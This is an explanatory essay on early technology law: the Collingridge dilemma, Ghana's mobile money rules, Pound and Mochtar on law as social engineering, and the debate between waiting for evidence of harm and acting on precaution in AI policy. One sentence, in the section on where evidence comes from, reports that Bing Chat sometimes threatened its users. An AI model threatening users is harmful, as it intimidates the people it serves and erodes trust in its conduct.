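# Can legislation steer a technology before evidence about its harms exists?

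## What does it mean to legislate before there is evidence of harm?

In 2008 the Bank of Ghana, the country's central bank, issued guidelines for branchless banking, which means banking through phones and through local agents such as shops, petrol stations and post offices. Its best-known form is mobile money, which lets people hold and send small sums by phone. Ghana's first mobile money service opened in 2009, according to Oxford Business Group, a publisher of country business reports, so the Bank's staff had no Ghanaian customers, frauds or failed providers to study when they wrote the guidelines. They did have examples from abroad. In *Regulating Transformational Branchless Banking* (2008), CGAP, an international body that works on poor people's access to finance, had just described two phone companies in the Philippines that offered something close to small-scale banking to about 5.5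 million people. The Bank's staff also worried that letting phone companies issue electronic money might unsettle the banks, though nothing in Ghana had yet borne out that worry.

An early law is a statute or other binding rule that a state makes before anyone has documented the harm it addresses. Acts of parliament, decrees and central bank guidelines all count. A law can be early in one country but not worldwide if the harm has been documented only abroad, as may happen when lawmakers copy a foreign statute. An early law steers a technology if it changes who builds the technology, how they design it, how fast it spreads or what people know about it, compared with what would have happened without the law.

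### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual starting point is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Croy (1996) lays out its argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know that it does or will do harm, and they have to be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to say what to change. Later the effects are plain, but change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". Collingridge called the two sides of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, the prediction horn and the control horn.

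His own example is the motor car. In 1908 engineers and governments could still have changed its design and use with little trouble, but they could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the changes in how people live. Those effects are now well known but almost impossible to undo. The parliamentary record fits this account rather well (Hansard, 1908). That July, British members of parliament complained to the government about fast cars that threw up dust and wore out the roads. One of them, Harold Cox, asked about banning from the public highway any vehicle able to do more than fifteen miles an hour on the level. If parliament had acted on that evidence, Britain would have had an early law on cars aimed at dust.

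Lead fits less comfortably on Collingridge's list. Nobody in 1908 could have known that refiners would later add it to petrol, but *Ethyl lead gas history* traces awareness of lead poisoning among workers back to Roman antiquity. Leaded petrol still did not leave the American market until 1986. For most of that time, people knew lead was poisonous but lacked control over its use.

Croy reads Collingridge as arguing that control gets harder because technologies become entrenched as they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson adds a political reason, which is that by the time regulators can see the harm, companies and users have a stake in the technology and will defend it. The pattern also occurs in developing countries. *Vorstellung eines sozioinformatischen Analyseansatzes zur Technikfolgenabschätzung*,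 a German bachelor's thesis (Krafft, 2021), reports that Collingridge also used the example of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield seed, fertiliser and farm machinery to developing countries from the 1960s. It was meant to prevent hunger, and its social and environmental damage showed only after farming had been reorganised around it.

In its strongest form the dilemma would make all control futile, but few people who work on it believe that. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge himself did not think it insurmountable. Parson objects to the first horn, that a new technology's harms are hard to foresee, because a new technology can do harm in an old way. A factory making a novel product, for example, still emits substances whose behaviour chemists already understand, and regulators can work from that. Parson thinks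 the dilemma is most severe when the causal mechanism is itself new, when the harm depends on how people and governments respond to the technology, or when the technology is a loose family of capabilities with no clear boundary. Croy similarly argues that forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the petrol car in 1908.

The second horn also needs a qualification, because early control is "easy" only for a state that can exercise it. This matters for most of the countries whose laws bear on the question. Parson breaks control down into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Together with money, these make up what lawyers call enforcement capacity, and a regulator with six staff may lack it at every stage of a technology's life. Enforcement is a concern even in Europe, where regulators are comparatively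 well funded. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 experts on AI rules there, few of them from industry, and found broad agreement that a law's staying power depends more on enforcement than on its technical detail.

### Kinds of not knowing

"We don't know if it is harmful" can describe several different situations. The simplest is risk, where people can list the possible outcomes and assign a probability to each. If a harm would cost $10 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the expected loss is $10,000, so a $5,000 safeguard that prevents it is worth buying.

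Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities can't be estimated reliably. If the chance in the example lies anywhere between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred, the expected loss lies between 1,000 and 100,000 dollars, so the same safeguard could be a waste of money or a bargain. Nuclear power in the 1970s was roughly in this position. People knew the event they feared, a reactor accident that spreads radiation, but the plants were too complex for anyone to calculate its likelihood with confidence, and accidents were too rare to estimate it from experience.

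Deep uncertainty is worse because people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The car in 1908 is a case of this, since nobody can begin the sum in the example when air pollution is missing from the list. Collingridge called this condition ignorance, and he thought people normally make decisions about new technologies in it. Croy replied that under complete ignorance there would be no reason to prefer one course over another, so a lawmaker might as well draw lots. Anyone who defends a particular early law is therefore relying on some forecast, however rough.

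Evidence also varies in strength. Sometimes there is none, either because nobody has used the technology or because nobody has looked for harm. If nobody has looked, the lack of evidence gives little reason to think the technology is safe. Sometimes the evidence is weak, such as a handful of incidents, a laboratory result, or experience from a country with different banks and phones. The experience of Philippine customers in 2008 was this kind of evidence for Ghana.

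Sometimes good evidence exists but the public does not have it. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki notes that a technology's early effects may be known only to its developers. A ministry may therefore lack evidence because developers are keeping it secret. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recall Collingridge's complaints that official rules can shield key facts from criticism and that a few experts can dominate a field. Their example of the second is a scientist named Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

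A company may also hold evidence without recognising it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes a data engineer who adds location data to a system that scores people for risk. The scores then partly reflect the demographic make-up of neighbourhoods. The engineer sees the change as routine data work, and the colleagues who worry about fairness never hear of it.

The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the science by independent experts, calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma" in the case of AI. Policymakers must either act on AI risks while the evidence is weak, or wait for better evidence and stay exposed to harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma but focuses on the moment of decision rather than on how a technology develops over time. Some of the evidence is no longer weak. Australia's Department of Industry, on its page *International AI safety report 2026*, summarises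 the latest edition as showing growing evidence of real harm, from help with cyberattacks to misleading information, while leaving open whether progress up to 2030 will stall, continue or speed up sharply.

### What an early law can do

An early law can open a market, though in many fields it would slow new products down. Parson describes the ordinary presumption as letting research and new products go ahead unless a strong and well-established public interest stands in the way. In banking, by contrast, a firm generally needs permission to take money from the public, so a cautious company stays out until the central bank writes a rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, calls Ghana's 2008 guidelines a notable catalyst for mobile money's debut.

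It can also prescribe a design or a business model. According to the Bank of Ghana's slides in EFInA's *Branchless Banking* (2018), the same guidelines required a financial institution to hold each customer's account and allowed only a "many-to-many" arrangement, in which every bank could work with every phone company.

Legislation can also forbid. Ghana's guidelines ruled out exclusive deals between one bank and one phone company, and Cox's fifteen-mile-an-hour proposal would have ruled out most of what the car became. Forbidding is close to prescribing, because a ban on fast cars is in practice an instruction to engineers about engines. But a ban rules out only what it names, so it leaves more options open than a prescribed model, which excludes every alternative.

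Fourth, a legislature can force information into the open. An information duty is a legal duty to disclose, test, record or report, with no limit on what anyone may build. For example, a government could have required producers of leaded petrol to publish blood tests of their workers from the start. Information duties suit evidence that companies hold privately, and they require less foresight from lawmakers than a ban does, but they still require some. Croy observes that in 1908 people had neither the foresight nor the means to monitor air pollution from cars, so nobody would have thought to require reports on it. The data engineer's case also suggests that a company can answer a regulator's questions honestly and still leave out the fact that matters.

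### How to tell whether a law steered anything

If a government passes an early law and ten years later the technology is widespread and has done little damage, the law may be the reason, or it may have had no effect. Judging whether the law steered the technology requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence is always indirect.

One approach is to compare countries that regulated differently. Tanzania got mobile money in 2008, around the same time as Ghana. By 2017, some 60 percent of Tanzanians had used it in the past year, while Ghana's first services attracted few customers, according to *Building Inclusive Payment Ecosystems* (2018). The two countries differ in many ways besides regulation, so comparing them alone cannot show whether regulation caused the gap. Comparing several countries with similar income, banking and phone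 coverage would be a better test.

Another way is to look for a break in the trend when the law changes. Ghana replaced its guidelines on 6 July 2015, as the mobile operators' trade body GSMA reported, and use of mobile money then grew dramatically. But it had already grown from 36.8 million transactions in 2013 to 106.4 million in 2014, according to Bank of Ghana figures in Oxford Business Group's account. A rise after the law is therefore weak evidence of the law's effect unless growth departs from its earlier trend. Companies that see a draft coming may also invest before the law takes effect, which would make the break appear too early.

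The most convincing sign that a law had an effect is often a changed design. CGAP's *Ghana* reports that CGAP staff had seen no other market ban exclusive partnerships, and that every phone company offering the service had signed up at least three partner banks, with one signing up nine. When an arrangement is rare elsewhere but appears exactly where a rule requires it, it is hard to explain without the rule. For an information duty, the equivalent would be a record that exists only because the law required it.

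This kind of evidence is good evidence that the guidelines changed the contracts between banks and phone companies, but it doesn't show whether any more people got accounts. Rules can also steer a technology badly. Four years after the guidelines, CGAP's *Unintentional Consequences* concluded that they had distorted providers' incentives in ways nobody intended.

### Three philosophies of timing

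People who have thought about when to legislate mostly fall into one of three camps.

Law as social engineering is the view that legislators can deliberately reshape society, not just write existing customs into law. The American jurist Roscoe Pound is its classic source, and lawyers working on development later adopted it.

Under the evidence-first approach, lawmakers wait for demonstrated harm or a well-supported estimate of risk before they pass binding rules. They can still fund research in the meantime.

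Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against a serious or irreversible threat. Its best-known wording, in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, applies to environmental damage and covers only cost-effective measures.

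## What did the tradition of law as social engineering claim, and how did it fare?

Roscoe Pound (1870–1964), who made the phrase "social engineering" famous in law, had fairly modest aims, though his view sounds like the most ambitious of the three. He was dean of Harvard Law School from 1916 to 1936. When he started out, most American legal theorists thought that deliberate lawmaking could achieve little. In *The Legal Philosophy of Roscoe Pound*, McManaman (1967) explains that rival schools had different reasons for this view. One believed that law grows out of a people's customs, so a legislature can only write down law that already exists. Another thought that scholars could deduce a perfect legal system by logic, which left nothing to invent. Even the followers of Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer who had trusted legislation more than almost anyone, came to doubt that it could make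 people happier. Pound called this attitude "juristic pessimism" and opposed it all his life.

### Pound's engineer

In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Law* (1922), Pound defines an interest as a claim or desire that somebody actually has, whether or not the law recognises it. The lawmaker or judge first lists these interests, then values them, chooses which to recognise and decides how far to protect each one when it conflicts with others. They must then consider whether courts and officials can secure the chosen interests. The aim is to satisfy as many wants as possible with the least sacrifice of the rest. Pound read legal history as slow progress towards that aim, and he ended the chapter by calling it "a continually more efficacious social engineering".

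Julius Stone, a legal philosopher in Sydney who had known Pound at Harvard, explained Pound's method in detail. *The Golden Age Pound* (Stone, 1962) repeats Pound's example of the truck acts, which dealt with employers who paid their workers in orders on the company's own store. The employer claims the freedom to make any contract he likes, and the worker claims the freedom not to be forced into a bad one by poverty. If a judge treats one of these as an interest of society and the other as a private grievance, he has effectively decided the case before hearing the arguments. So Pound wanted both claims put on the same level, usually as interests of society. The employer's claim becomes everyone's interest in secure contracts, and the worker's becomes everyone's interest in a decent individual life.

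The method does not show how to weigh two competing interests once they are placed on the same level. Pound wrote of securing the most interests with the least sacrifice, and Stone objected that "most" and "least" mean nothing without a unit. Pound doubted that anyone would ever find an absolute scale. He instead used what he called jural postulates, the expectations that people in a civilised society must be able to rely on. Two of these are that others will keep their promises, and that anyone who keeps something likely to escape and do damage, such as an animal, will contain it. He also admitted that in practice the pressure of competing demands pushes the compromises in different directions.

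McManaman reasonably calls the engineering metaphor "somewhat misleading". An engineer carries out a plan drawn up in detail beforehand, whereas Pound's jurist adjusts claims already in conflict. Pound wanted a working compromise for the time and place, and he expressly denied that jurists could draw a legal chart for all time. He also gave much of the work to judges. Rossi's *The Search for the "Workable Legal Precept"* describes Pound's "judicial empiricism" as trial and error, in which courts look for a rule that works in the case before them. Pound distrusted government agencies that took over judges' work because he thought officials lacked the training for it and tended towards absolutism.

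Pound's politics followed the same line, at least later in his life. Liberty Fund's *Pound and the Law* describes him as preferring slow change through the courts to the sweeping federal programmes of Roosevelt's New Deal. By his retirement in 1947, according to *Time*, some of his "eager social engineers" seemed to him ready to scrap the foundations of American law.

McManaman reports one view of Pound's that does resemble steering. Using traffic rules as his example, Pound thought law must form good habits and not wait for them to develop, even if people can't see the sense of a rule at first. But traffic rules govern drivers who are already on the road, and lawmakers can observe their collisions.

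This limits what Pound's theory can offer on early law. His method works from people's claims, and hardly anyone has a claim about a technology's effects before it spreads. An inventory of interests in the motor car made by his method in 1908 would have included dust but not lead in petrol. Courts are no quicker, because a judge usually needs a dispute. They can apply the postulate about dangerous things to a new machine without a new statute, but they will mostly do so after the machine has got out of control. On timing, Pound was therefore closer to the evidence-first approach than the word "engineering" suggests.

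### When the state wants more than its citizens ask for

Lawyers in newly independent countries wanted to use the phrase "social engineering" differently. Their governments' plans often went beyond what most people were asking for. Stone recognized this difficulty early, using India as his example.

India's Five Year Plans came from a democratic government, but Stone thought that only a small part of the country's 430 million people had demanded what the plans set out to deliver. He wrote that about three-quarters had no particular demands to make of the state. The planners worked from statistics, such as 25 to 30 million people constantly unemployed and an average rural working day of two hours. They also aimed to get villagers to want things. In 1959, starting in Rajasthan, officials tried giving elected village bodies the job of proposing projects, hoping that demands would follow.

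Stone concluded that this path "turns the theory of interests upside down". In Pound's theory, people make claims and lawmakers then respond to them, but the Indian legislator was writing law to produce the claims. Stone's description of villagers as having nothing to ask for is doubtful, since Indian peasants had fought landlords and colonial officials for decades. His logical point still holds, because it only requires that lawmakers pursue some goals most people have not asked for.

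Pound had replied to an earlier version of this criticism that new claims do emerge, and that a lawmaker can find them in law reports, parliamentary debates and committee reports, and the proceedings of trade and labour associations. Stone thought this worked only where society changes at a moderate pace. New technology makes finding such claims harder still, because before a product arrives the people with an organised claim to press are mostly those who hope to sell it. Stone also argued that advertising and organised persuasion can manufacture demands, and that a lawmaker then cannot tell a real want from a planted one.

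He also noticed that Indian governments had to win elections in which every adult could vote, so parliament could get ahead of public attitudes, but not too far.

### Mochtar's version

Mochtar Kusumaatmadja of Indonesia made the best-known attempt to build a national doctrine from Pound's ideas. He took a master's degree at Yale in 1956, became dean of law at Padjadjaran University in Bandung, and served as minister of justice from 1974 to 1978 and then as foreign minister for ten years. He held both posts under President Suharto, whose New Order government made "development" its slogan. *Mochtar Kusumaatmadja* (Latipulhayat, 2014), a sympathetic account from Padjadjaran, sets out Mochtar's argument.

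Mochtar reasoned that a developing society is by definition a changing one, and that law's job is to keep that change orderly. Law can't do this if it trails behind events, so it has to be the main driver of development. Court decisions can help, but he thought legislation was faster and more rational than case law or custom. He called law used in this way a tool for renewing society, and warned that it demanded far more knowledge than lawyers usually have.

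This changes Pound's theory by making parliament, instead of the court, the main place where the engineering is done, and by letting a development programme set the direction, with citizens' existing claims playing a smaller part. Indonesian teaching has tended to blur the change. Another article by the same scholar, *Roscoe Pound* (2014), compares Pound's lawyer to a bridge builder, who first makes a plan, then collects the materials, then adjusts. Pound's theory includes the adjusting, but McManaman could not find the plan in it. Latipulhayat notes that Mochtar never wrote about Pound at length, though the influence is plain.

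The Indonesian wording also caused trouble. Mochtar first translated "tool" as *alat*, then later switched to *sarana*, which is closer to "means". Some Indonesian scholars read the switch as a concession to critics who said "tool" makes law mechanical, something the state applies to people. Worse, others translated "social engineering" as *rekayasa sosial*, and *rekayasa* can also mean a plot to harm someone. Latipulhayat finds *sarana* softer than *alat* but doubts the change matters much, since Indonesians use the two interchangeably. Another scholar, Romli Atmasasmita, would drop both words.

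The more serious objection, a political one, was that Mochtar had given Suharto a legal excuse for whatever the government called development. Latipulhayat answers that Mochtar wanted law to correct the course of development as well as guide it, and that he insisted on power being subject to law. This is a fair account of Mochtar's intentions, but a doctrine that lets legislation lead depends on the quality of the legislature, and Suharto controlled Indonesia's. The worry also applies to present-day democracies, where Szpojankowski (2019), in *Law as a Social Engineering Tool*, sees possible threats to civil liberties from Pound's ideas.

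Satjipto Rahardjo, a legal sociologist in Semarang, made a different criticism. His "progressive law" movement held that law exists to serve people, and he wanted judges and officials to look past the text of a statute when following it would produce injustice. That demand is awkward for a programme led by statutes, because an official free to depart from the text can also depart from the plan. Romli later tried to combine the two schools.

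Mochtar's definition of law is his most useful idea for the question of timing. He wrote that law includes the institutions and processes that make rules effective in real life, as well as the rules and principles themselves. On that definition, a statute with no agency to carry it out is unfinished law, however well written. Both the critics who accused Mochtar of putting too much faith in written statutes and some governments that admired him seem to have overlooked this.

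### The Seidmans' drafting method

Ann Seidman, an economist, and her husband Robert Seidman, a lawyer, tried to give civil servants practical guidance on what to write in a bill, which neither Pound nor Mochtar had done. They taught in several African countries from the 1960s on, and later trained drafters in Asia as well. Their manual *Legislative Drafting for Democratic Social Change* (2001), written with Nalin Abeyesekere, sets out four steps for drafters to follow, along with a report they should write on the evidence to accompany the bill.

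If the problem is overloaded minibuses, for example, the drafter begins by describing it and naming the people whose behaviour contributes to it. These are the drivers, but also the owners who rent out the buses and the police who let them pass.

The second step is to explain each group's behaviour. The Seidmans offer seven headings for this, with the acronym ROCCIPI: rule, opportunity, capacity, communication, interest, process and ideology. The existing rule may be vague, or drivers may never have heard of it (communication). If there are no checks on rural roads, they always have the opportunity to break it. A driver may lack the capacity to cover the day's rent with fewer passengers, and has an interest in a full bus because it earns more. Process is how the person reaches the decision, which may involve a cash target the owner sets each morning. Ideology covers beliefs, such as a feeling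 that it is wrong to leave a neighbour standing at the roadside.

The drafter designs a remedy only after finding the causes, and the remedy has to address them. If the daily target drives the overloading, higher fines for drivers will mostly produce larger bribes, and a rule about rental contracts may work better. The drafter compares the costs and benefits of the options. The last step is to monitor what happens once the law is in force and revise it.

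The drafter asks the same seven questions about both the public and the enforcing agency, such as the police or a ministry, because the agency's behaviour can be part of the problem too.

The first step is the hard one for an early law. If nobody uses the technology yet, there are no drivers to interview, so the drafter has to guess what people will do or borrow observations from abroad. The questions about the agency can still be answered, because anyone can find out today whether a regulator has enforcement capacity and some reason to act, even when the product it will regulate is years away. A drafter facing an unknown technology can therefore still do about half of the Seidmans' work, the half that governments in a hurry tend to skip.

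### The movement turns on itself

American universities and aid agencies were meanwhile exporting legal reform, in work that those involved called law and development. Abel and Trubek (2021) recall that in 1969 the United States Agency for International Development gave Yale Law School $1,000,000 for a Program in Law and Modernization. Yale promised to study legal obstacles to modernisation, assess what modernisation projects needed from the law, and train lawyers for the work. The grant also carried an implicit Cold War promise to spread American liberal ideas about law. David Trubek, who helped to conceive and run the programme, had been a lawyer for the aid agency. The title of his memoir, *From Legal Missionary to Critical Scholar* (2021), suggests how his views later changed.

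In "Scholars in Self-Estrangement" (*Wisconsin Law Review*, 1974), Trubek and Marc Galanter called the movement's working assumptions "liberal legalism". These assumptions were that the state is the main source of control in society, that it deliberately makes general rules to reach social goals, that courts apply those rules to everyone alike, and that people mostly obey. Trubek and Galanter argued that few of the countries receiving advice fit this description. Many had authoritarian governments, deep inequality and courts that reached only a small part of the population. More effective law there might simply make the government and the rich more effective. They were not sure the assumptions fit the United States either.

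The disappointments of the law and development movement are weaker evidence that law cannot steer society than their reputation suggests. The movement was small and short-lived and had little influence on development policy, so it was hardly a fair test. Trubek and Galanter did establish that a better legal instrument is not a benefit in itself, an objection Indonesians also raised against Mochtar.

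A year earlier, in "Law and Social Change" (1973), the American anthropologist Sally Falk Moore had given a better account of why laws miss their targets. She argued that groups between the state and the individual, which she called semi-autonomous social fields, make their own rules and can enforce them. One of her cases was the trade in expensive dresses in New York. The union contract set strict terms, but seasonal rushes made them impossible to keep. Union representatives overlooked the breaches, contractors gave them gifts in return, and anyone who insisted on following the contract exactly soon had no business partners.

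Her other case was the Chagga, who farm the slopes of Kilimanjaro in Tanzania. After independence the government declared all land public property, but Chagga families went on obtaining and passing down plots through relatives and neighbours much as they had before. On this account, people always have existing obligations when a new law takes effect, and they often follow those instead of the law.

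Moore called these groups only "semi-autonomous", though, because they bend to outside rules as well as resisting them. The Seidmans' headings can be read as a partial answer to her, since process, interest and ideology are where a drafter would discover such obligations before writing the bill. A drafter with a few months and no anthropologist might not find them.

By the 1980s confidence had fallen in the United States too. Galanter wrote in *The Legal Malaise or Justice Observed* that Americans' sense of law as "a potent instrument for addressing society's problems" had frayed or disappeared. He was describing a mood during a period of deregulation, and the mood among legal scholars has changed before.

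### Borrowed law

Most of the argument so far rests on single cases and personal experience. In "Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect" (2003), the economists Daniel Berkowitz and Jean-François Richard and the legal scholar Katharina Pistor tried to measure a closely related effect. They studied legal transplants, which are laws that one country copies or adapts from another's legal system. Robert Seidman had already proposed a "law of non-transferability of law", by which the same rule will produce different behaviour in a place with different institutions.

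Their sample covered 49 countries. They scored each country's "legality", meaning how well its legal institutions work in practice, using ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that the government would seize property or break its contracts. They then looked at how each country had acquired its formal legal order. Some had developed it at home, while others had borrowed it but either adapted it to local conditions or had a population that already knew its basic principles. The rest had received foreign law with neither advantage, often from a colonial power.

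Countries in this last group had less effective legal institutions. How the law arrived explained more than whether it belonged to the English, French, German or Scandinavian family, which earlier economists had emphasized most. The manner of arrival was also strongly linked to national income, though indirectly, through legality.

The finding supports Seidman and Moore, with two cautions. A country able to choose and adapt foreign codes, as Japan did in the nineteenth century, probably already had a capable state, which may explain both the careful borrowing and the good courts. The study also covers whole legal orders, most of them adopted long ago, so it cannot show that a single borrowed statute on, say, electronic payments will fail. A narrow technical rule may work better in a new country than a civil code would, particularly if the companies it governs already follow it elsewhere.

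### When an early law should work

If these writers are right, an early law should work best where some group already wants what it requires and a body exists to apply it. If no group wants the rule, officials face resistance from everyone at once, as with Moore's dressmakers and farmers. Even people who do want it have nowhere to take a complaint if there is no body to apply it. Lawmakers can check both conditions on the day a bill is introduced, before there is any evidence of harm, which is an advantage over waiting. Indonesia's data protection law and its plans for AI rules have since provided further tests.

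The first condition has a problem. If everyone affected already wants what a law requires, they would probably have done it anyway, and the law will appear to succeed without changing what they do. A law can only make a difference where interests conflict and the state helps the side that would otherwise have lost. A small bank shut out by an exclusive contract and a worker paid in store vouchers are both on that side. People whom a new technology may harm are often not in that position, because they do not yet know they are the ones at risk.

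## Should lawmakers wait for evidence or act on a plausible threat?

People who do not know that a technology puts them at risk will not ask for a law about it, so lawmakers have to decide for them. The main argument for waiting is that lawmakers do not know the risks either. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the American law professor Dickinson (2026) makes one of the most forceful cases for this view. He argues that new technology seldom needs new statutes and that legislatures often do damage when they rush to write them.

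### The case for waiting

Dickinson starts from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge a central planner would need is scattered among individuals, who have never put much of it into words. Legislators writing rules for self-driving cars would have to understand the sensors and the software, which is already difficult. They would also have to know how local roads and weather affect the cars, and how much danger people in each place will accept in return for convenience. Many people could not say how much danger they would accept until they had to choose.

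Dickinson doubts that legislators can write wise laws on generative AI when researchers still disagree about alcohol after at least a century of interest in the subject. One recent American review finds that a single drink a day raises the risk of cirrhosis and several cancers, while another associates moderate drinking with lower mortality overall. He argues that legislators would only "ossify guesses into rules". But the example supports him less than it seems to. Governments didn't have to find out whether moderate drinking is healthy before they licensed bars, set a minimum drinking age and punished drunk drivers, and a law can be better than none even if it falls well short of ideal.

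Dickinson also expects new rules to favour the companies that lawmakers want to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, since each company has a lot at stake and each voter very little. Dickinson's main case is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. After a property developer paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, legislators rushed out their own bill to head it off, partly using lobbyists' wording. In its assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. More recently, Mississippi required social networks to check their users' ages, and Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating there.

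These cases are good evidence that technology laws can burden small firms, though as Dickinson notes, the California act did widen people's rights. They are weaker evidence about when to legislate. An industry has the most money and lobbyists once its product is widely used, and by then researchers are likely to have documented the harm. A legislature worried about industry influence might therefore do better to act while the industry is still small. It is too late to do that with AI, since several of its largest developers were rich before they started working on it.

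Dickinson also argues that existing law already covers most of what people fear. In 2023 an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, began legal action over ChatGPT's false statement that he had gone to prison for bribery. In common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law case by case, a company that carelessly publishes a damaging falsehood can be liable whether or not a person composed it. In 1983 an American court applied this principle to a telephone company that had printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

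Dickinson admits that self-driving cars are harder for courts, because a crash may result from the workings of a neural network that nobody can interpret. But when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, a court can presume carelessness and leave the defendant to disprove it. This doctrine helped drivers who sued Toyota over cars that suddenly accelerated, even though their expert could not identify the software fault with certainty. Dickinson would let courts keep adapting old rules in this way. He borrows the phrase "permissionless innovation" from the policy writer Adam Thierer for the idea that a technology should be legal until it demonstrably does harm.

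Liability law works when the victim survives, can tell which company is responsible and can reach a court that will hear the case. Trubek and Galanter doubted that people in much of the developing world could reach such a court. The company must also be able to pay, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Dickinson suggests private insurance for losses that are nobody's fault, but insurers set premiums largely from past claims, and a new technology has none.

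Dickinson's history of technological scares includes the lift. American states once barred anyone under eighteen from operating a lift that moved faster than 200 feet a minute. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Some of these rules were silly, but lawmakers passed them when newspapers were already printing lurid accounts of deaths in lifts. Other lift laws of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem sensible. The lift laws suggest that frightened legislators write some bad rules whether or not anyone has documented the harm.

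In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers proposed a milder version of the evidence-first approach in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal". They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. For example, if a chatbot gives out a poison recipe that anyone can find in a library, the marginal risk is small.

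How long lawmakers wait for evidence depends on what they count as evidence. Health officials mostly look for randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also act on forecasts drawn from theory. If a reasoned forecast counts, lawmakers who wait for evidence may sometimes act before anyone has been hurt.

### Where the evidence comes from

The AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent people from ever producing it. They invite readers to guess who wrote three quotations that are hard to tell apart. One is from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third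 is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, before the governor vetoed it. The paper also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance is weaker evidence against the evidence-first approach than it might seem. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor was resisting evidence that existed. A lawmaker who sincerely followed the evidence-first approach would have acted. The tobacco industry's use of an argument also does not show that the argument is wrong.

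The ozone layer is a better precedent. Scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction led people to check, according to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Casper and colleagues quote. If everyone had waited for detected damage before taking the threat seriously, fewer people would have looked for it.

Casper and colleagues' stronger point is that companies can affect which evidence exists. In early 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. American lawyers also advise companies to be careful about writing dangers down, because opposing lawyers may show those records to a jury.

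Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group, and testers can easily check that it doesn't, but the model may still associate the group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to measure. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before exploding on its tenth launch, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

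Most AI research comes from a handful of countries, and Western work on fairness tends to concentrate on race and gender. In India, caste, religion and 22 official languages matter at least as much. If a ministry in Delhi or Accra waits for published evidence, the evidence it gets may be about other countries.

Evidence can also be biased toward overstating harm, which Casper and colleagues hardly discuss. During the comic-book scare of 1954, a psychiatrist told a US Senate subcommittee that comics had been "a distinct influencing factor" for every delinquent or disturbed child his team had studied. Alarming evidence can reach legislators quickly because it makes news. Lawmakers who accept that the evidence is biased still have to work out the direction of the bias for each technology.

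### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a system, and process regulation limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to delay a substantive rule. For process rules, they think it is a reason to hurry. Most of the process rules they propose are duties to provide information.

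Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for AI regulation. Governments would set up public institutes to study and test AI. Developers would register their most advanced systems and record what each is for, how large it is, how much computing power they used, what risks they found and how they plan to reduce them. They would also document how they protect the system from theft and whether they can shut it down. Outside assessors would check the risks. After release, developers would monitor how people use the system and report serious incidents. Officials would see the full documents, the public would see an edited version, and courts could compare one company's documents with its rivals'. The last two goals are labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine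 of the fifteen goals, Britain and the United States had only the institutes, and no jurisdiction had adopted the goal of letting courts compare companies' documents.

Dickinson wants courts to lead, but courts can judge a company's care only from the evidence it leaves, and a well-advised company leaves little. A duty to document would make companies keep that evidence, so it should interest him more than it probably would. He might still object that paperwork burdens small firms most. Casper and colleagues would limit that burden by applying the duties only above some threshold of cost or computing power, though they accept that such thresholds are a poor guide to danger. A threshold that wrongly triggers a reporting duty only makes a company fill in some forms, whereas a wrongly triggered ban may kill a useful product.

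They call that risk practically negligible, which is plausible for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The government's work of reading the reports is easier to overlook. A regulator with six staff could receive more reports than it can read and learn nothing from them.

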